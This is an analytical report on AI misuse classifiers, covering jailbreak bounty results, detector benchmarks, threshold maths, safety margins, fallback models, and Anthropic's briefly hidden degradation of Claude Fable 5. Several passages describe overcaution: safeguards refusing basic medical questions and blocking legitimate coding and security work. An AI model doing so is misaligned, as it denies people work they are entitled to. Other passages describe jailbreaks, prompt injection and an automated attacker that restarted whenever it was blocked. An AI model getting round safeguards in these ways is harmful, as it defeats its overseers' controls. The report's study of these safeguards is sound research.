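Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the final system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. A weakness counted as serious if an attack drew out answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, even though it uses a small fraction of the older system's compute.

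The test result is much weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the others. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and testers would have found one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Since testing the first two systems, Anthropic had also raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the questions and given testers sample questions with the marking criteria. Most of these changes helped the testers, which counts in the final system's favour, but the new questions may have been harder or easier than the old ones.

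The absence of a universal jailbreak is also provisional. Paid testers didn't find one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. All of the test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results don't show how a similar design would perform in a long coding session, where the classifier has to distinguish fixing a flaw from exploiting it.

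### Specialised classifiers and general models

A provider could ask a capable general model whether each request is harmful instead of training a classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using three kinds of prompt. Their trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run, even though they came from a smaller model.

Soon afterwards, an outside test seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark that compared five commercial detectors with general models asked only to label a request harmful or benign. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.926 out of 1, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best of the five detectors, Nvidia's NeMo, scored 0.820 and wrongly flagged 18.9%. Two of the others, LLM Guard and Prompt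 Guard, caught none of the plainly worded questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers concluded that the commercial detectors recognised surface features of known jailbreaks but had little ability to interpret the content.

The general models often answered requests that they had correctly labelled harmful when asked separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to 30% of cases, and Mistral Large in more than half. This supports keeping a separate check even when the main model can recognise misuse.

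A year later, specialised detectors had caught up with general models on part of the task. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems. The specialised Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of plainly harmful requests with no false positives, in 0.19 seconds per request. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with 0.3% false positives, in 0.72 seconds. These false-positive rates are low because the test was easy. Its harmless examples excluded borderline requests, such as those a penetration tester would make.

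Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks and counted how many each system flagged. Specialised jailbreak detectors flagged a median of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models. One commercial product, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. These results suggest that the detectors were still reacting more to the form of a request than to its purpose, but they don't predict everyday error rates, because few ordinary users write like this. Newer general models mostly improved by raising fewer false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while catching about the same share of harmful ones.

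Neither benchmark included Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic doesn't offer them to outsiders as a separate product. They also don't fit neatly into either group, since each is a general language model that Anthropic has trained on one policy. That combination may be why they avoided the failures of the detectors in the first BELLS test, but this is a guess without an outside comparison.

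The most relevant comparison for coding is from the AI company Reflection AI. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for the company's Beam model on more than a million labelled passages, most of them from long sessions in which an AI agent used software tools. Unlike Anthropic's linear probe, it carries a memory of earlier text from token to token. The researchers compared it with Kimi K3, a general model given the policy in a prompt, and set each detector to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3.

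Part of that lead may come from how the passages were labelled. A language model labelled both the training and test passages by working through a long series of policy questions, so the probe was tested on labels from the same source it had learned from. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being caught from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to it.

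Kimi K3 produced fewer false positives than the probe. Of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged about 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one. Kimi K3 had the advantage of judging whole sessions, however, while the probe had to score every token as it arrived. On single cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. A stricter threshold reduced the probe's false positive rate to 2.0%, but the probe then caught only 67.6% of the harmful requests.

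## Setting the threshold: how many harmless requests to block

A trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks the exchange if its score reaches a threshold the provider has set. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests, while raising it does the opposite. The provider can change the threshold without retraining anything, so this is the quickest way to make a classifier stricter or more lenient.

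Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds based on the share of harmless sessions they were willing to interrupt. They ran their probe on 3,846 harmless sessions and set it to flag 38 of them, or 1%, then made a second version that flagged up to 5%. They counted whole sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt one. In new sessions, the 1% setting caught 80.2% of those containing misuse, with a false positive rate of 0.98%. The 5% setting caught 94.1%, with a false positive rate of 5.44%.

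Given 1,000 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones, the lower threshold would catch 139 more of the harmful sessions and interrupt 45 more of the harmless ones. That ratio depends on half the sessions being harmful, and the share in real traffic is far lower. If one session in 1,000 were harmful, the same change would interrupt about 320 more harmless sessions for every extra harmful one it caught.

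### Why most blocks are mistakes

Suppose that a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and can choose between two thresholds.

| | Moderate threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful exchanges caught | 95% | 99% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 1% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 95 | 99 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 5,000 | about 100,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.1% |

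Even at the moderate threshold, fewer than 2% of blocked exchanges are harmful. The low threshold catches four more harmful exchanges but also blocks about 95,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 24,000 for each additional harmful exchange caught.

The last row of the table comes from the formula

share of blocks that are correct = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are harmful), *d* is the share of harmful exchanges caught, and *f* is the false positive rate. When *d* is already 95%, improving it can barely change the result. The false positive rate matters far more, because it can easily differ by a factor of 20 between two thresholds.

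Researchers who search the web for text in rare languages have the same problem. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits an example in which a classifier is used to find 10,000 documents in a rare language among 100 billion. It finds 9,900 of them, but a false positive rate of 0.01% adds 10 million documents in other languages. On a test set where half the documents were in that language, the classifier would have seemed 99% accurate.

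Rates this low are also hard to measure. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* harmless examples, its true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Anthropic reported zero false positives for a nuclear weapons classifier that it tested on hundreds of synthetic prompts, some of them harmful. Even if 300 of the prompts were harmless, the true rate could plausibly be 1%, which wrongly blocks 100,000 exchanges in the table. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless examples with no errors.

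### A rule for when to block

A threshold can be right even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless, because a missed attack may do far more damage than a wrongful block. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *C* the harm done by blocking a harmless request, and *H* the harm prevented by blocking a harmful one.

If the provider blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, since the block is a mistake only when the request is harmless. If the provider allows it, the expected cost is p × H. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

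p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the cut-off falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The provider should then block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though 4,999 out of 5,000 such blocks would be mistakes.

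The next table applies these weights to the two thresholds above. Each total is the number of wrongful blocks, counted as 1 each, plus the harm from the misses.

| Cost of one miss | Total cost with no classifier | Moderate threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,050 | about 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 55,000 | 110,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 505,000 | 200,000 |

The low threshold produces about 100,000 wrongful blocks and one miss. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks, the total is equivalent to about 110,000 wrongful blocks. At that ratio, the moderate threshold is best. If a miss is only ten times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider does better with no classifier. The low threshold becomes worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 24,000 times as bad.

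Lowering the threshold is justified only if enough of the additional exchanges it blocks are harmful. If missing a harmful exchange is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, at least 0.01% of those additional exchanges must be harmful. The low threshold blocks about 95,000 exchanges that the moderate threshold allows. Only 4 of them are harmful, or 0.004%, which is too few to justify blocking them. The average across all the low threshold's blocks, 0.1%, is misleading because the moderate threshold would also catch 95 of the 99 harmful exchanges it includes.

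### What belongs in C and H

A good fallback lowers *C*. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". If a fallback makes a wrongful block a tenth as harmful, a miss that used to do as much harm as 10,000 wrongful blocks now does as much as 100,000, and the low threshold becomes the better choice. But the fallback also answers attackers, so *H* includes only the extra harm they could have done with the stronger model. If the weaker model can do the same task, the block prevents no harm.

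The rule also allows the first stage of a cascade to flag many requests. A false alarm there only triggers a second check, so *C* is close to zero.

*H* is easy to overestimate for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. It should be the harm multiplied by the chance that blocking this particular exchange prevents it. One answer rarely determines whether someone succeeds in making a weapon, and the chance is lower still if the same help is available elsewhere. If a provider instead enters the full harm of a pandemic for every suspicious question, the cut-off falls almost to zero and the system blocks nearly everything.

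### Turning scores into decisions

The rule requires the probability that an exchange is harmful, but a classifier's score usually isn't that probability, because harmful examples make up a far larger share of training sets than of real traffic. Suppose a classifier was trained on a set that was half harmful, and its scores are accurate for that set. Content it scores at 90% is then nine times as common among harmful exchanges as among harmless ones. If only one real exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the actual probability that an exchange with that score is harmful is about 0.009%.

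That falls just short of the 0.01% cut-off, so a provider using this cut-off should block requests that score above about 91%. Almost every request just above that threshold would be harmless, so it is less lenient than it sounds.

In practice, providers don't know the base rate or the value of *H*, so they use simpler targets. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This limits the burden on users without requiring an estimate of how common misuse is, but the threshold doesn't depend directly on how harmful the misuse would be.

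Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the two error rates, giving the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because these weights apply to rates and harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, the weighting still treats a single missed attack as worse than a single wrongful block. At the hypothetical base rate of one attack per 100,000 requests, it implies that one missed attack is about as bad as 10,000 wrongful blocks.

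The Google researchers originally gave false positives 50 times the weight, but changed this because the probes missed too many attacks. Under the original weights, the type of probe they eventually selected flagged 0.21% of harmless coding prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. Under the new weights, it flagged 0.7% and missed 8.6%. The threshold may not account for all of this difference, because the researchers also used the weights to choose among 100 training runs.

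### Keeping to the target after launch

A threshold that meets its target in testing can miss it in use. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts at a false positive rate of 1%. If the real rate is 1.5%, the analysts have 750 to read. That half-point difference would be hard to notice in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages.

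The paper examines conformal calibration as a remedy. The provider first collects scores for a set of known harmless examples. For each new request, it computes

(1 + the number of harmless examples that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + the total number of harmless examples)

and blocks the request if the result is at or below the target rate. With 1,999 harmless examples and a target of 0.05%, it blocks only requests that score higher than every example. On average, the false positive rate then stays within the target, however poor the classifier is.

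This guarantee holds only if new harmless requests resemble the examples. They could differ when a provider releases a better coding model and people start using it for different work. The method also doesn't limit how many attacks get through, so even a classifier that blocks 0.05% of requests at random could meet the target.

### How small rates add up

A false positive rate of 0.05% means one wrongful block in 2,000 harmless exchanges, which seems negligible. But someone who has 200 exchanges with a model, and whose chance of a block is the same and independent each time, has a

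1 − (1 − 0.0005)^200 = 9.5%

chance of at least one wrongful block. A programmer could easily reach 200 exchanges in a few days.

Real blocks aren't independent, because a classifier gives similar requests similar scores and people tend to repeat the same kind of work. Suppose 10,000 people each make 200 harmless requests, and the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the 2 million. If the blocks fell at random, about 950 people would have at least one request blocked. If they all fell on 100 security researchers, each would have an average of ten requests blocked, and the other 9,900 people would have none. The overall rate is 0.05% in both cases, but in the second case the researchers have 5% of their requests blocked.

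Classifiers for cybersecurity show this pattern. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as harmless coding prompts. *NormDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, sets one threshold for a whole website, then tests whether the false positive rate stays acceptably low in each section, such as news, reviews or recipes. An AI provider could run the same check across fields such as virology, network administration and ordinary programming.

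Clustering also affects the decision rule, which treats every wrongful block as equally harmful. Ten wrongful blocks may leave one person unable to do their job with the model, but would only mildly inconvenience ten people if each lost one answer.

### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The decision rule produces such a margin whenever a miss is much worse than a wrongful block, because a request then has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. Anthropic says the margin is there to reduce misses and to act as a buffer against jailbreaks.

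The buffer is easiest to see with logits, where a higher number means a more suspicious exchange. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every request's logit by 2, and the threshold is either 0 or a stricter −3.

| Request | Original logit | Logit with jailbreak | Threshold of 0 | Threshold of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | −0.5 | Jailbreak gets through | Still blocked |
| Probably harmless | −2 | −4 | Allowed even without a jailbreak | Jailbreak gets through |

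With the stricter threshold, the jailbreak unlocks only something that was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and said in June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. However, the stricter threshold also blocks every honest request that scores between −3 and 0. The buffer also works only against jailbreaks that lower the score modestly. One that lowered it by 5 would get the harmful request past both thresholds.

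Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The model was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so a missed harmful request could do more damage, and Anthropic expected attackers to work harder to gain access to that ability. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, also says that Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model both safely and quickly.

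Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Two days after the release, Anthropic's developer account on X, ClaudeDevs (2026), said in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives for a while.

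False positives can fall even when the margin is wide. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cybersecurity abilities, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A more accurate classifier gives fewer harmless requests a suspicious score, so the same margin contains fewer of them. Part of the reduction also comes from the new permission to search for vulnerabilities.

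### When a wider margin improves safety

Widening the margin helps only if the newly blocked requests include enough harmful ones. Anthropic's explanation of the margin gives no figures for how much more misuse the wider one catches, but Kramár and colleagues' two sets of weights allow a rough comparison. Switching from one set to the other halved the share of short attacks missed. It also cut the share missed among attacks that another model had disguised from 69.6% to 42.5%, a drop more than three times as large in percentage points. This supports Anthropic's argument that a stricter threshold is especially useful against jailbreaks, although about two in five disguised attacks still got through.

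The benefit of the low threshold may also be larger than the base-rate table suggests, because attackers can try again. The low threshold catches only four more of every 100 harmful exchanges than the moderate one, but it reduces the share missed from 5% to 1%. If each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker needs on average 100 attempts at the low threshold, compared with 20 at the moderate one. The 80 extra attempts give the provider more chances to notice the attacker and close the account. If nobody acts on the failed attempts, or if the attacker can easily open new accounts, the low threshold only delays the attack.

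When attackers and defenders make the same request, moving the threshold can only block or allow them all. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a certain kind of exploit is malicious, and the classifier can't distinguish it from the rest. If missing a malicious request does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being malicious. Each of these requests has a 0.1% chance, so the provider should block them all. If a miss does only 100 times as much harm, the cut-off rises to about 1%, and the provider should allow them all.

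For these requests, *C* can include harm to security as well as frustration. A defender whose request is wrongly blocked may take longer to fix a flaw, which gives attackers more time to exploit it. If the margin delays enough repairs, it can cause more harm from attacks than it prevents.

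## Choosing what happens when the classifier fires

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can refuse it, pass it to a weaker model, secretly make the answer worse, hold the answer for further checks, or restrict the user's account. When misuse is rare, most flagged requests are harmless, so the provider's choice will mostly affect legitimate users. It also determines how much an attacker learns from each attempt.

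| Response | What a wrongly flagged user loses | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The answer, and sometimes a long task already under way | That this wording failed, and perhaps which classifier caught it |
| Fall back to a weaker model | The difference in quality between the two models | The same, if the provider announces the switch |
| Degrade the answer secretly | Quality, and the chance to notice or appeal | Very little from any single attempt |
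| Hold for review | Time | That the request may have looked suspicious |
| Restrict the account | All use of the model, including for unrelated work | That the provider has connected the attempts to the account |

### Refusal and fallback

Fable 5 falls back to an Opus model in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who build it into their own software get a refusal by default, with a category their program can read. They can send the request to another model themselves or have Anthropic do so automatically.

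An honest developer can see from the category that a safeguard stopped the request, rather than a fault in their program, but an attacker can see which classifier to work around. Even a refusal with no explanation helps the attacker. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and it restarted or rewound the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it, which it could do only because it knew when it had been blocked.

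An honest user loses more from a refusal when the model is partway through a long task. Toolathlon tests whether a model can complete office and research tasks using many different applications. In 324 trials of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the fallback model took over in 11 and the classifiers ended another four outright, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of trials, and would have reached 79.0% if all four had succeeded. In OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer with a mouse and keyboard, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

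### Holding an answer or restricting an account

OpenAI describes delay as its first, milder response to a user who may be breaking its rules. It holds back the answer while it runs more checks, then either releases it in full or stops the request before any text appears. A wrongly flagged user who passes the checks loses only time. An attacker who fails them sees none of the answer, whereas a classifier that stops an answer midway lets part of it through. The delay may suggest that the request looked suspicious, but slow answers have many other causes.

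OpenAI's account restrictions are much harsher. In its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI asks developers to attach a safety identifier, a stable code for one of their users, to each request. If OpenAI has high confidence that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that identifier from its models, and the user's later GPT-5 requests return an error. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a mistaken block appears to be permanent for that identifier, even if the user's other work has nothing to do with biology or chemistry.

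The identifiers are optional, but they protect a developer's other users. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. With identifiers, OpenAI can block only the user responsible. That user could easily evade the block by opening a new account with the developer, so OpenAI asks developers to prevent this.

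A provider can base an account restriction on several flags, which are better evidence than one. At the moderate threshold in the earlier example, a single flag is correct only 1.9% of the time. If an account's exchanges are either all harmful or all harmless and the classifier's errors are independent, two flags in two exchanges raise the probability of misuse to 97%.

In practice, wrongful flags are concentrated among certain users. The security researchers in the earlier example averaged ten each, so a rule that closed accounts after two flags would close nearly all of theirs but wouldn't affect most programmers. Before restricting an account, a provider needs evidence that distinguishes misuse from legitimate work that looks suspicious, such as a review of what the person was trying to do.

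### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it secretly degraded the model's help with frontier AI development, including software for training large models and AI chip design. It did so because it worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original system card, which said that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The card listed three possible methods:

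- changing the prompt that the model receives
- using steering vectors, which alter the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves.

Interfering with a model this way can have side effects. Anthropic later reported that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. It also saw apparent distress in the model, but said the launched version did not increase this distress.

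Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could still be heavily affected. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic and received all the interventions, about 30% of their requests would be affected. If they instead used the model ten times as heavily as the average customer, about 3% of their requests would be affected.

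Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. However, he argued that secretly weakening the model misled its users, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research too. He no longer felt able to trust the model in his own work.

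Other critics objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported that Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its power over them. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried that the limits would hold back AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

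Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days of launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and developers would get a reason for each refusal. This answered Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

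The hidden version could also harm people whose requests it never affected. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Someone comparing Fable 5 with another model couldn't know which results to exclude. A user who sees a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere for the answer.

### Why visibility was expected to cause more false positives

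ClaudeDevs explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas Anthropic could target a hidden one more narrowly. Suppose an attacker sends 50 versions of a forbidden request. If the provider visibly blocks 49 of them, the attacker knows which wording worked and can reuse it. If the safeguard is hidden and all 50 receive plausible answers, the attacker has to work out which answers are good. A provider that announces its blocks can compensate with a wider safety margin, but this causes more false positives.

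This reasoning is sound, but secrecy probably offered less protection here than it would in other fields. A company that builds AI models could test the code it received, put the same question to a competitor's model, or read about the safeguard in the system card. Students and small research groups would have had fewer ways to detect a weakened answer, so secrecy may have worked best against them, although Anthropic had the least reason to stop them.

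Secrecy also made false positives harder to count. ClaudeDevs said that hiding the safeguard let Anthropic ship quickly with very few false positives, but users can't report mistakes they don't know about. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report wrongly flagged requests so that it could improve the classifiers. Visibility may therefore cause more false positives at first but make them easier to reduce later.

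### What fallback costs in performance

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much fallback lowers performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points. The 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error, so it is unlikely, though possible, that the gap is due to chance.

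The system card doesn't explain the gap, but a footnote on Anthropic's launch page attributes it to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened" (quoted by the technology blogger paddo, 2026, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*). Paddo argues that none of the tasks involved cybersecurity, so the entire loss was on work the safeguards were never meant to affect.

The card mostly supports him. It describes the benchmark as emphasising work such as computational biology, physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and making graphics chips run faster. These are only examples, so the 66 tasks may include a few related to security. The word "earlier" in the footnote suggests Anthropic ran the test with an older version of the safeguards. If so, users of the released model may have lost less than five points.

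The June models showed a similar gap on an older version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier fired and Anthropic had Opus 4.8 do the rest of the task. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 in the other trials, the 3.7-point gap between them came entirely from the trials where a classifier fired, and the success rate in those trials must have been about 18 points lower than Mythos 5's on the same tasks.

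That is far more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 across the whole benchmark. The affected tasks may have been especially hard for Opus 4.8, or it may have done worse at continuing work another model had begun. Chance could also explain much of the difference.

### Prompt injection and the fallback model

Fallback can also make users less safe. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Although the user is the victim, the hidden text can set off a misuse classifier and cause a switch to a weaker model.

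Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection with fallback turned on. The table below separates the attacks that the fallback models handled from those that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The results exclude Anthropic's separate defences against prompt injection. Figures marked "about" are calculated from Anthropic's published percentages.

| Test | Share handled by fallback | Successful attacks on fallback models | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 |
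|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
| Coding, original attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Operating a computer | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Browsing the web | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |

In both coding tests, every successful attack came through the fallback model. Most successful attacks in the browser test did too, and of those 21, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5. Fallback made no noticeable difference on the fixed set of attacks, which the security company Gray Swan had collected from public competitions.

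These results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.8. The classifier determined which attacks reached each model, and it may have left Fable 5.1 with the weaker ones. The attacks may also have been better suited to older models, because Gray Swan had trained the original coding attacker against earlier Claude models and Anthropic had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with fallback turned off, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

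One reply to this criticism, which paddo accepts, is that the tests are supposed to trigger the classifier. Gray Swan's fixed attacks, for example, try to make an agent steal private data or compromise a system, which a cybersecurity classifier should detect. A 95% fallback rate in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how often fallbacks would occur in ordinary coding.

This explains only why fallback was so common in the tests. A real attack on a user's agent may also trigger the classifier, and a model that is easier to fool may then take over with the malicious text still in its context. For prompt injection, refusing is safer than falling back because it would stop the attack, though it would also leave the task unfinished.

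Anthropic relies on other defences to reduce this risk. Probes that look for injected instructions cut the stronger coding attacker's overall success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browser test, the probes and a classifier that checks the agent's actions together stopped every attack on Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Requests the stronger model would have refused

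Fallback can also weaken the protection from a model's own refusal training. If a classifier intercepts a harmful request to Fable 5.1, an older model responds instead and may help where Fable 5.1 might have refused. To look for this effect, Anthropic had AI investigators run about 720 simulated investigations of each model with its safeguards on. Fable 5.1 with fallback behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, whose classifiers could block it but not switch models. Anthropic attributed the difference to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

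The practical harm may be small, because the fallback models are also less able to provide uplift. Anthropic says that at scores this low, the misuse measures mostly reflect a willingness to give slight help rather than how dangerous that help is. The comparison also understates the effect of fallback on cybersecurity, because Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers and so helped with forbidden hacking slightly more often.

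These side effects depend on which model takes over. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 for biology and AI development. Opus 5 produced working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8 in the June test. Switching the cybersecurity fallback to Opus 5 could give honest users better answers, but it would also give attackers a model that is much better at writing exploits.

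## Measuring the cost to legitimate users

Outsiders have mostly had to judge how much wrongful blocks affect legitimate users from public complaints and providers' published averages. In 2026 the two sources seemed to conflict. Some programmers and scientists complained that they could barely use the newest models, while Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Both can be true because the blocks are spread very unevenly across users.

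### Complaints about coding tools

In early April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had stopped helping with exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had handled days before. One of them, Tim Becker, got the same error each time he tried to resume a session, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb. Once something in a conversation had triggered the safeguard, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and the researcher had to start again.

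Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7 with stricter safeguards. Complaints about Claude Code on GitHub had been rising since October 2025. In April, users filed more than 30 complaints about usage-policy blocks on seemingly harmless content, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register. Users described blocks on prompts in Russian, cybersecurity lab material and work in structural biology. Some said the safeguards still blocked them when they used the model through their own software, even though Anthropic had approved them for security work.

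Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, confirmed the problem in a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. A reply on Cursor's behalf said that the errors came from Anthropic, that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6, and that Cursor was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code". Since Cursor serves many customers, this is stronger evidence than one user's complaint, but the reply gave no numbers.

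Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made similar complaints between May and July. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, counts at least ten such reports on GitHub since April, from people doing system administration, routine maintenance and defensive security. One user reported that false positives had interfered with the identity check for OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which is supposed to reduce them.

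Vaughan also describes a failure in a separate safeguard called Guardian, which reviews the agent's actions. On 9 July, OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for Guardian. Guardian then reportedly mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. In the release note that Vaughan quotes, OpenAI confirms that it rolled back a "prompting regression" but doesn't mention the uploads, so that detail rests on Vaughan's account.

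Complaints can reveal new kinds of failure, but they are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Anthropic needs only one good report to learn that its classifier has trouble with Russian. But thirty complaints could represent 30 affected people or 30,000, and the count rises as a product gains users, even if the classifier stays the same. Programmers already know how to report a bug on GitHub, whereas a nurse who gets a weaker answer probably won't report it. Press coverage encourages more people to complain, and users who switch to another model without complaining aren't counted. The provider also has to check each complaint, because someone who wanted malware would also describe the work as innocent.

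Some complaints are about the rule rather than the classifier's accuracy. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* that developers objected to blocks on commissioned game work and complained of a "blanket category rule". If the rule does cover commissioned work, a more accurate classifier would block more of it.

### What Fable 5 turned away

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5, with its deliberately strict safeguards, refused well over 5% of questions on both MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases. The MedQA questions it refused covered basic anatomy, physiology and pharmacology. The RareBench cases it refused most often were standard presentations of inherited metabolic diseases.

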